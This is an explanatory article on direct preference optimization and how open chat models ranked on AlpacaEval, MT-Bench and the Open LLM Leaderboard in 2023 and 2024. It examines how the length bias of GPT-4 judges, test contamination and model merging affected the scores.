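# DPO-tuned models on open leaderboards and the correction for answer length, 2023 to 2026

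## Background: DPO and the leaderboards of 2023

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind the leading chat assistants of the time. From autumn 2023, open chat models (those whose weights anyone can download) trained with DPO filled the top of three public rankings: AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. So did merges of such models, which combine the weights of two or more fine-tuned models without further training.

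Part of that rise came from longer answers. DPO tends to make a model's answers longer, and GPT-4, the OpenAI model that scored two of the three rankings, tended to favour longer answers. The Open LLM Leaderboard used no judge, so its top places need a different explanation, which involves test questions in the training data and repeated rounds of merging and selecting models.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

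A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually begin to fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers. The SFT model can hold a conversation, but it has not been trained to distinguish good answers from passable ones. Developers teach that difference with preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred answer. Raters only have to choose between the answers, which is easier than writing one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with SFT and uses the pairs in two further stages. First, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to score preferred answers higher than dispreferred ones. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model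 towards high-scoring text. A penalty keeps the language model close to the SFT model, because the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data.

The reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the rewards $r$ of two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

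Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and only the difference between the rewards matters. The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from it, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift.

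This problem has a known solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned that solution round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs nothing else. What remains is the DPO loss:

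$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ is the dispreferred one (the loser). $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole answer $y$ given the prompt $x$, and the average is over all pairs in the dataset. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, defined as beta times the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. This reward is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was at the start.

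Before the first training step, the two models are identical, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes the preferred answer about 148 times more likely and the dispreferred one 148 times less likely, the implicit rewards become 0.5 and −0.5, the modelled chance that a rater picks the preferred answer rises to 73 percent, and the loss falls to 0.31. A factor of 148 requires only a small change per token, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). For an answer of 200 tokens, a rise of 2.5 percent per token is enough. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift produces the same gap in reward, so the model ends up closer to where it started.

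Each update raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss constrains only the gap between the two answers. Nathan Lambert, who worked on some of the early DPO models, notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, but that of the dispreferred answer falls more.

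DPO needs less computation than RLHF because it uses no separate reward model and the language model generates no text during training. The answer pairs come from a fixed file. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a short loop that computes the probabilities of the two answers under the reference model and the model in training, then calculates the loss and updates the latter. Training runs on a model of seven billion parameters typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 graphics processors, or 32 to 64 processor-hours, which an individual can rent. Lambert notes that computing the reference model's probabilities once, in advance, halves peak memory. By January 2024, a tutorial, *RLHF in 2024 with DPO & Hugging Face* (2024), covered the whole process on a single graphics processor with TRL, a free software library.

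For *Zephyr*, Tunstall and colleagues made preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a free public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers rated by GPT-4. They took the highest-rated answer as preferred and one of the other three at random as dispreferred. AlpacaEval's developers paid crowd workers $300 per thousand comparisons, a rate at which 64,000 pairs would cost about $19,000. DPO still took some months to catch on. Lambert attributes the delay to a search for the right data and suitable settings, above all surprisingly low learning rates. The DPO learning rate in *Zephyr* was a fortieth of the SFT rate.

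### How the rankings scored a model

Chatbot Arena came closest to measuring what people liked. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a website where visitors type any question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one before seeing the models' names. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. Its operators used them to compute Elo ratings, as in chess, so the gap between two models' ratings implies an expected win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats the Arena as a "silver standard" because it was the largest public evaluation by people but its visitors may reward surface features over accuracy.

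Developers who want to compare ten versions of a model in one afternoon cannot wait for thousands of people to vote, so they use an LLM judge. This is a language model, usually GPT-4 in this period, that scores answers or picks the better of two.

AlpacaEval used such a judge to compare models with a baseline, an older OpenAI model called text-davinci-003. In the version current in autumn 2023, a model answered 805 fixed instructions, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the baseline's and picked the better one. The software shuffled the order of the two answers because judges tend to favour whichever comes first. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the model won, with identical answers counted as half a win, so the baseline itself scores 50.

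There seemed to be good reason to trust AlpacaEval's scores. On about 650 instructions that four crowd workers had each judged, its GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority 69.2 percent of the time, while a single worker agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7 percent of the time. Across 22 models, GPT-4's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking. The judge also cost $13.60 per thousand comparisons, less than a twentieth of the cost of human workers.

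The weak baseline caused trouble at the top of the table, though. By autumn 2023, according to the figures that Tunstall and colleagues collected, Meta's open Llama 2 Chat 70B won 92.7 percent of its comparisons, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 2 at 91.4 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 89.4. Few users would have ranked the three that way. AlpacaEval's developers had themselves cautioned that their instructions might not represent advanced use, and that this probably made the best closed models look closer to the open ones than they were. (AlpacaEval 2.0 later switched to a much stronger baseline, GPT-4 Turbo.)

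MT-Bench, which came from the same group as Chatbot Arena, consists of 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each reply on a scale of 1 to 10, without comparing it to a baseline, and the model's score is the mean over all 160 replies. (*Zephyr* describes the benchmark as having 160 questions, which is the number of turns.) Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 6.86, well below GPT-3.5 Turbo at 7.94 and Claude 2 at 8.06, so MT-Bench and AlpacaEval could rank the same models very differently. As with AlpacaEval, the judge's verdicts agreed well with people's. When Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 58 expert raters and left out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a rater 85 percent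 of the time, and two raters agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

The Open LLM Leaderboard was instead meant to put every model through the same questions in the same order, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. The company, which hosts most open models, built it because developers were publishing scores from set-ups that nobody else could reproduce. At first, the leaderboard ranked models by their average score on four multiple-choice tests. ARC asks school science questions, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible next step in a sequence of actions, MMLU covers 57 subjects from the humanities to the sciences, and TruthfulQA is built around popular misconceptions.

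Tests of this kind score a model on the probabilities it assigns to the answer options, without having it write an answer. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives an example from MMLU, a question about how glucose enters a muscle cell, with four options including "via protein transporters called GLUT4". The software feeds the question to the model and reads the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text. The model scores a point if the correct option has the highest probability.

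Scores still depended heavily on the test set-up. The leaderboard's first version compared the probabilities of the full text of the answer options, while the test's original code compared only those of the letters A to D. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 48.8 percent by the first method and 63.6 percent by the second. Hugging Face then moved towards the original method. Scores could therefore be compared within the leaderboard, but often not with scores from elsewhere.

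In autumn 2023, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (clefourrier, 2023) announced three more tests for Hugging Face's leaderboard. In WinoGrande, the model picks one of two words to fill a gap. In GSM8K and DROP, it has to produce its own answer. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and DROP consists of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a passage of text. Software rather than a judge checked the answers to both against a key. Hugging Face withdrew DROP after only a few weeks because of faults in the scoring.

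### Where a longer answer can win

Suppose someone asks two models how to stop a bicycle chain from squeaking. The first replies: "Wipe the chain with a dry rag, put a drop of chain oil on each link, pedal backwards for half a minute, then wipe off the excess." The second replies: "A squeaking chain is a common problem for cyclists of all levels, and luckily it is easy to fix! First, wipe the chain with a dry rag to remove dirt. Next, put a drop of chain oil on each link, making sure not to miss any. Then pedal backwards for half a minute so that the oil spreads evenly. Finally, wipe off the excess. Regular maintenance will keep your bicycle running smoothly for years to come."

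Both answers contain the same four steps, but the second is nearly three times as long. A judge that has to pick a winner can easily rate the second as more thorough. If it picked the longer answer in 60 percent of such cases, the model that padded its answers would have a 60 percent win rate against an equally good rival. Over 805 instructions, the standard error would be under two points, so the lead would not look like chance.

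Zheng and colleagues used a deliberately crude test for this tendency, which they call verbosity bias. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude judged the longer version better in 91 percent of cases, while GPT-4 did so in only two of the 23, or 9 percent. GPT-4's result is less reassuring than it looks, because a list that appears twice is easy to spot. The test did not cover padding like that in the bicycle example, which repeats nothing word for word.

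When two ordinary answers differed by more than 30 characters, AlpacaEval's judge preferred the longer one 68 percent of the time. Some of that preference is justified, since longer answers often contain more, and the crowd workers also chose the longer answer 64 percent of the time. Yet always picking the longer answer matched the crowd workers' majority 62.2 percent of the time, only seven points below GPT-4's 69.2 percent. AlpacaEval's developers suspected that the workers' preference for length was partly a result of how the judgments had been collected. The public AlpacaEval table carried a caution that the judge may favour models with longer outputs or models fine-tuned on GPT-4's own outputs. A related concern was that the DPO models had learned from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated the answers.

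A judge that shares people's preference for longer answers does little harm as long as nobody exploits it. Dubois and colleagues argue in causal terms that length can predict preference well at first but stop doing so once developers optimise for the score. Their experiment on AlpacaEval 2.0 shows how much the score could be manipulated. They compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers, which gives a win rate of 50% by definition. Telling the model to be concise lowered the win rate to 22.9%, and telling it to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. Some of this difference is fair, because a terse answer may leave out something useful and extra detail may help. But the model's knowledge was the same in all three runs, and 41 points is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

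MT-Bench is open to the same effect, even though GPT-4 grades each answer separately there. Zheng and colleagues found that separate grading and direct comparison gave the same winner in at least 95 percent of the cases where neither method produced a tie. A preference that decides GPT-4's comparisons will therefore also affect its grades.

If the bicycle question were a multiple-choice item with the options water, chain oil and sand, the two models would not write anything. Each would assign a probability to "chain oil", so the habit of opening with a remark about cyclists of all levels could not affect the score. The scoring software can correct for the length of the options, but the options are the same for every model. On the leaderboard's generated-answer tests, longer answers if anything lowered scores. DROP's scoring compared the words a model produced with the words of the correct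 answer, so surplus text reduced the score. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on the problem reports that strong models with long answers scored worse for this reason. Hugging Face later found that the way GSM8K cut off answers had also lowered the scores of many verbose models.

Scores on judged and fixed-answer tests can diverge even when answers aren't padded. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 3,000 good conversations, which raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 but its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on a set about 77 times larger produced scores of 6.00 on MT-Bench and 47.1 on MMLU. The small set was enough to teach the model a style that GPT-4 rated highly, but teaching it the knowledge tested by MMLU took far more data.

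Longer answers might have helped a model earn a high win rate on AlpacaEval or a high grade on MT-Bench, but they could not have raised its MMLU or ARC score. DPO models still did very well on the Open LLM Leaderboard. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, March 2024) reported that nine of the leaderboard's top ten models had used DPO somewhere in their training. Either those models had become better at picking the right option, or they had seen the questions before, or their makers had tried many variants and kept the ones that happened to score well.

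## Autumn 2023: Zephyr and Tülu 2 raise their judged scores, and their answers grow longer

In October 2023 a team at Hugging Face released Zephyr-beta, a seven-billion-parameter chat model that scored higher on MT-Bench than Llama 2 Chat 70B. A month later the Allen Institute for AI applied the same DPO settings to three sizes of Llama 2 and released the models as Tülu 2. The two projects made DPO on UltraFeedback the standard recipe for open chat models. The Tülu 2 team also reported the average length of each model's answers before and after DPO, and the answers grew longer as the scores rose.

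### The recipe and Zephyr's scores

Zephyr-beta began as Mistral 7B, then the strongest open pretrained model of its size. Tunstall and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then ran DPO on the UltraFeedback pairs for three epochs (full passes through the data), with $\beta$ at 0.1 and a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Ivison, Wang and colleagues copied these DPO settings for Tülu 2 in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), but they started from Llama 2 and used their own SFT mix of 326,154 examples, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models. They were surprised that settings chosen for a 7B model also worked at 70B, where training took about a week on a 512-core TPU machine.

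Zephyr-beta scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B. Its AlpacaEval win rate of 90.6 percent was two points below the larger model's but slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Tunstall and colleagues advised caution about the AlpacaEval result because, as AlpacaEval's developers had warned, its prompts might not represent real or advanced use. Zephyr-beta scored far below the proprietary models on MT-Bench's mathematics and coding questions, which partly illustrated this concern.

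A shorter trial in the same paper gives a better idea of what DPO itself contributed. The SFT model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench and 85.7 percent on AlpacaEval, and after one epoch of DPO it scored 7.00 and 86.1 percent. The AlpacaEval difference could easily be chance, because it is 0.4 points and each win rate has a standard error of 1.2, although the paper describes a large increase on both benchmarks. One more epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers lowered the scores to 6.19 and 78.5 percent, which suggests that imitating the preferred answers was not enough and that DPO's gain came partly from comparing them with worse ones.

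After the first epoch of DPO, the model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly, which is normally a sign of overfitting (memorising the training data instead of learning something general). Two more epochs did not lower its benchmark scores, and the three-epoch version became the released model.

An example in the paper's appendix shows how the answers changed. The models had to find a startup's total investment in software over two years if it invested $8,000 in the first year and half as much in the second. The SFT model answered $16,000 in one sentence. The DPO model worked through each year and correctly answered $12,000. The models then had to find the third year's investment if the startup halved the amount again. The SFT model answered $8,000. The DPO model correctly answered $2,000, but added an unrequested three-year total of $12,000, which should have been $14,000.

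Tunstall and colleagues say that they picked this example to show the model at its best. It still shows why length is hard to judge, because the extra text in the first reply was the working that led to the right answer, while in the second it introduced a mistake. GPT-4 did not reliably detect such mistakes. When Zheng and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials, but in only three when it also had a reference solution. AlpacaEval's judge receives the instruction and the two answers but no reference solution.

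Tunstall and colleagues named the use of GPT-4 as a judge as the main limitation of their study, because GPT-4 was known to favour models that were trained on its outputs or that gave "verbose, but potentially incorrect" answers. They did not report how long Zephyr-beta's answers were.

### Tülu 2 before and after DPO

Ivison and colleagues tested every Tülu 2 model after SFT and again after DPO. Each pair shared the same base model, SFT data and test questions, so any difference beyond chance came from the DPO stage. They used GPT-4-0613 as the judge for all their AlpacaEval runs, because AlpacaEval did not yet specify a version. They tested several well-known models in the same way. In their results, "Tülu 2+DPO" is the model after DPO, and Xwin-LM is a family of open models trained with reinforcement learning.

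| Model | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Average answer length on AlpacaEval (characters) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 73.9 | 1,248 | 6.30 |
| Tülu 2+DPO 7B | 85.1 | 1,437 | 6.27 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 78.9 | 1,034 | 6.70 |
| Tülu 2+DPO 13B | 89.5 | 1,414 | 7.00 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 86.6 | 1,011 | 7.49 |
| Tülu 2+DPO 70B | 95.1 | 1,414 | 7.89 |
| Zephyr-beta 7B | 86.3 | 2,721 | 7.35 |
| Xwin-LM v0.2 13B | 91.0 | 2,748 | 7.01 |
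| Xwin-LM v0.1 70B | 95.8 | 1,797 | 7.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0613) | 91.8 | 1,416 | 8.39 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 91.2 | 1,090 | 9.18 |

DPO raised Tülu 2's AlpacaEval win rate by 11.2 points at 7B, 10.6 at 13B and 8.5 at 70B. On MT-Bench, the 7B model did not improve, and the 13B and 70B models gained only 0.3 and 0.4 points. The gain still made Tülu 2+DPO 70B the best open model on the MT-Bench leaderboard at the time. On AlpacaEval, it ranked second among open models, just behind Xwin-LM 70B.

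Zephyr-beta's 86.3 percent is four points below the figure in its own paper, while Llama 2 Chat 70B's score rose from the 92.7 percent that Tunstall and colleagues had listed to 94.5 percent. Differences of a few points between AlpacaEval scores from separate papers therefore meant little in 2023, and it is safest to compare scores within one table.

DPO changed scores much less on tests without a judge. MMLU scores changed by half a point at most (from 50.4 to 50.7, from 55.4 to 55.3, and from 67.3 to 67.8). On GSM8K's math problems, the 13B model gained 3.5 points and the 70B model lost 1.5. Ivison and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of these comparisons because UltraFeedback contains some of its prompts. They concluded that DPO had not significantly changed what the models could do, apart from their ability in languages other than English.

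The evidence for that exception came from TydiQA, a test in eleven languages that gives the model a passage containing the answer to a question. DPO lowered the score from 46.4 to 44.5 at 7B, from 53.2 to 39.7 at 13B and from 53.6 to 35.8 at 70B. At 70B the loss lowered the average over the suite's seven tests from 73.8 to 72.1, even though they included AlpacaEval. Ivison and colleagues attributed the drop to training data that was almost entirely English. Longer answers may also have contributed, because TydiQA, like DROP on the Open LLM Leaderboard, scores how closely the words of a reply match those of the correct answer. A model that gives the right answer in a full sentence therefore loses points. The paper does not separate the two explanations.

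The large, consistent gains thus appeared on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 chose the winner. They could still be real, because preference training is supposed to improve how clearly a model explains things and how well it follows instructions, and MMLU does not measure either.

### How much could length explain?

Average answer length rose by 15 percent at 7B, 37 percent at 13B and 40 percent at 70B. AlpacaEval's judge usually chose the longer of two answers, so win rates would probably have risen somewhat even if the new answers were no better than the old ones, though it is hard to say by how much.

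DPO raised the win rate by the fewest points at 70B, where length grew most, which seems to count against length as the cause. But the 70B model already won 86.6 percent of its comparisons before DPO, so it could gain at most 13.4 points. DPO removed 43 percent of the losses at 7B, 50 percent at 13B and 63 percent at 70B, so by this measure the gain increases with the growth in length. Three pairs of models are too few to decide between these readings.

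Other rows of the table show that length cannot fully explain the win rates. Among the three models without DPO, the 70B model wrote the shortest answers and had the highest win rate, 12.7 points above the 7B model, so model size clearly mattered more than a couple of hundred characters. The DPO versions of Tülu 2 also scored close to models that wrote much longer answers. At 7B, Tülu 2+DPO was 1.2 points behind Zephyr-beta with answers about half as long, despite starting from a weaker base model. At 13B, it was 1.5 points behind Xwin-LM, also with answers about half as long. If GPT-4 had simply rewarded every extra character, these gaps should have been far larger. But extra length may stop helping once an answer is clearly longer than the baseline's, in which case Tülu 2 could have gained most of the benefit at 1,400 characters.

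The OpenAI models' results are stronger evidence that AlpacaEval did not measure quality alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a slightly higher win rate than GPT-4, at 91.8 percent against 91.2, and its answers were 30 percent longer. Tülu 2+DPO 70B beat both, at 95.1 percent. The judge was GPT-4-0613, so it picked Tülu's answers over the baseline's more often than it picked its own. On MT-Bench, also judged by GPT-4, the order was reversed by a wide margin, with GPT-4 at 9.18, GPT-3.5 Turbo at 8.39 and Tülu 2+DPO 70B at 7.89. Length probably accounts for part of this disagreement. The questions also differ, since MT-Bench includes mathematics, coding and follow-up requests, while most of AlpacaEval's instructions are simple.

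The table also doesn't show why Zephyr-beta wrote almost twice as much as Tülu 2+DPO 7B after nearly identical DPO training. Their base models and SFT data were different, and nobody had published the length of Zephyr's answers before DPO. Its verbosity may have come largely from UltraChat. Ivison and colleagues remarked that their models were dramatically less verbose than other open ones and left the reason to future work. Neither team compared the models at equal length, which would have been necessary to isolate the effect of length.

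### Earlier evidence of length bias

By then the suspicion about length was several months old. In June 2023, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of twelve instruction datasets and on two mixtures of them, then evaluated the models on AlpacaEval. The win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. This measure differs slightly from length because it ignores repeated tokens.

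One of those datasets contained short worked reasoning problems, with target answers averaging 53 tokens. Training on it raised the model's GSM8K score from 14.5 to 40.0, but the resulting model won only 6.0 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons. Another, Open Assistant, contained conversations written by volunteers, with answers averaging 213 tokens. Training on it barely changed the GSM8K score, which reached 15.0, but produced an AlpacaEval win rate of 58.1 percent.

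Wang and colleagues did not think GPT-4 was judging answers by token count alone, and their correlation does not prove that it was. Datasets with long answers were often better in other ways, for example because they came from real conversations with ChatGPT. But the study's human raters disagreed with GPT-4 about one pair of models. GPT-4 gave a 7B model trained partly on OpenAI outputs a higher win rate than a 65B model trained only on data written by people (48.6 percent against 43.4). The 65B model did better when 18 expert raters marked whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it met the request without significant errors or repetition.

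AlpacaEval's developers had considered the problem when they chose their judge. They advised against any judge that preferred the longer answer more than about 70 percent of the time. One variant of their GPT-4 judge agreed with the crowd workers' majority slightly more often than the standard version did, but it chose the longer answer 75 percent of the time, against 68 percent for the standard version, which they recommended. When only one of two answers contained a list, the standard version chose that answer 69 percent of the time, while the crowd workers did so 61 percent of the time. The public table showed each model's average length beside its win rate, under the caution about long outputs, but it ranked the models by win rate alone. Below the table, the developers acknowledged that it was unclear whether more verbose answers were more useful.

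These findings, like the repeated-list test in the MT-Bench paper, concerned judges. Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied training in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), released in October, the same month as Zephyr. They asked how much of the improvement from RLHF is simply added length. They trained LLaMA 7B models with RLHF on three sets of preference data: human judgments of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). Average length rose on all three, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

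To isolate the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. Better answers of a given length would have raised the reward within the bins. On WebGPT, the overall reward rose by 0.82, but the reward within the bins rose by only 0.02. The gain came mostly from the model writing longer answers, which the reward model scored higher. Singhal and colleagues attributed roughly 70 to 90 percent of the gain to length for WebGPT and the dialogues, and about 40 percent for Stack Exchange.

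Training with a reward based only on length, in place of the reward model, reproduced most of the improvement over the SFT model. However, a panel of simulated raters built from OpenAI models judged that improvement, and such raters may also prefer long answers. The experiment therefore shows that length was enough to raise scores from an LLM judge of that period, though people might have been less impressed.

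The preference data's bias toward longer answers seemed too small to explain all this. Always choosing the longer answer matched the recorded preference in 55.7 percent of WebGPT pairs, 59.6 percent of Stack Exchange pairs and 63.1 percent of dialogue pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. However, reward models learned little from most pairs and relied heavily on a minority of easy ones, in which the longer answer usually won. Their confident errors came mostly from scoring the longer answer higher.

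Removing the length imbalance from the data helped on Stack Exchange. A model trained on the balanced data wrote shorter answers than the SFT model, 148 tokens against 203, and the simulated raters preferred it to the ordinary RLHF model 57 percent of the time. So preference training could improve answers there without lengthening them. On the dialogues, balancing the data made the model worse.

These results came from RLHF with a separate reward model, which DPO does not use. An appendix to the paper follows up the Tülu 2 finding by covering DPO on the same three datasets. Answers still grew longer, though by less than with RLHF in each case. They went from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on the dialogues.

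### Lambert's doubts

Nathan Lambert, a co-author of both the Zephyr and the Tülu 2 papers, discussed their scores in *RLHF progress*, a November 2023 post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He called AlpacaEval and MT-Bench the best available proxies for whether people like a model, but said that both had clear problems.

Some of Lambert's doubts were about noise. Tunstall and colleagues had chosen the final Zephyr by comparing MT-Bench scores across different numbers of SFT and DPO epochs, and Lambert noted that people often regard differences of that size as within the margin of error. He wrote that research labs commonly take the highest score and move on. The Tülu 2 team had done something similar. Its 70B model gained about five points on AlpacaEval in the first epoch of DPO, four in the second and very little in the third, but the team kept the three-epoch version "for mostly vibes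 reasons". It had made only one such run, so it could not measure how much the scores varied by chance.

Lambert was also unsure that the points measured the right thing, given the biases of a GPT-4 judge. He reported that many people suspected longer answers explained much of the success on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, and that many already considered a model stronger if it had the same win rate with shorter answers. Tülu 2 did well by that informal rule because its answers were relatively short. His team had noticed this at once but did not understand the cause well enough to explain it in the paper. GPT-4 had also rated the UltraFeedback answers as well as judging the finished models, and he worried that this might be a form of contamination that is hard to measure.

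He wrote that he still expected DPO to have a future and that users of Zephyr and Tülu 2 seemed happy with the models. He was waiting for results from Chatbot Arena to get a better idea of how Tülu 2 compared with other models. The site's operators planned to host the 70B version for a week or two and let visitors vote.

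## December 2023 to spring 2024: DPO-tuned merges and contaminated data on the Open LLM Leaderboard

On 14 December 2023, *LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO*, a chat model with seven billion parameters, ranked third on the whole Open LLM Leaderboard. viethq188 announced the rank on the model's page, with an average of 73.92 over the six tests. Meta's Llama 2 70B, ten times as large, averaged 67.87. The same day, the developers of Jan, a free chat program, merged LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO with another high scorer to make *trinity-v1*, whose page lists an average of 74.8.

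Longer answers could not have produced these scores, because the leaderboard had no judge to favor them. The results on the separate tests narrow down the possible causes. *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) lists the leaderboard scores of several well-known models beside those of SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct, the model it introduces. The table combines some of these scores with those of the two 7B models, rounded to one decimal place.

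| Model | Average | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (pretrained) | 61.0 | 60.0 | 83.3 | 64.2 | 42.2 | 78.4 | 37.8 |
| LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO | 73.9 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 82.1 | 69.1 |
| trinity-v1 (7B) | 74.8 | 72.3 | 88.4 | 65.2 | 69.3 | 82.0 | 71.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct | 74.2 | 71.1 | 88.2 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 64.8 |
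| Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct (47B) | 72.6 | 70.2 | 87.6 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 81.4 | 60.7 |
| Llama 2 70B (pretrained) | 67.9 | 67.3 | 87.3 | 69.8 | 44.9 | 83.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 72B (pretrained) | 73.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 60.2 | 82.5 | 70.4 |

Trinity-v1, a 7B model, averaged 6.9 points higher than Llama 2 70B across the leaderboard's six equally weighted tests. It was 24 points ahead on TruthfulQA and 18 on GSM8K, which together added 7.0 points to its average. The differences on the other four tests roughly cancelled out. On MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, trinity-v1 was almost five points behind Llama 2 70B and only one point above the pretrained Mistral 7B.

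Some of this gap is expected, because the Llama 2 row is a pretrained model and fine-tuning normally raises scores on both TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct is a fairer comparison because it is also tuned. Trinity-v1 still beat it by 2.2 points, despite trailing it by six on MMLU, and again its whole lead came from TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Users soon found signs of contamination on these same two tests.

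### How people merged models

A model's weights are a long list of numbers. If two models share an architecture and descend from the same pretrained model, combining their weights number by number can produce a third model that works. Hugging Face hosted many fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B that could be combined this way.

The simplest method is to average the weights. Most of the December merges used spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) instead, which treats each block of weights as a vector and moves from one model's vector to the other's along an arc:

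$$\mathrm{SLERP}(w_0, w_1; t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\, w_0 + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\, w_1$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the two models' weights, $\Omega$ is the angle between them, and $t$ runs from 0 (the first model) to 1 (the second). SLERP differs most from a straight average when the angle is large. If two vectors of length 1 are at a right angle, their straight average has length 0.71, while the SLERP midpoint has length 1. The weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same 7B model usually point in nearly the same direction, so the two methods give similar results.

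The recipe for trinity-v1 is about twenty lines long. In the attention layers, $t$, the weight given to LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, falls from 0.65 near the input to 0.35 near the output, so that model supplies more of the early layers and the other parent, GreenNodeLM-7B-v1olet, supplies more of the late ones. In the feed-forward layers, the proportions are reversed. Jan's developers give no reason for these values and thank another user for the "secret sauce".

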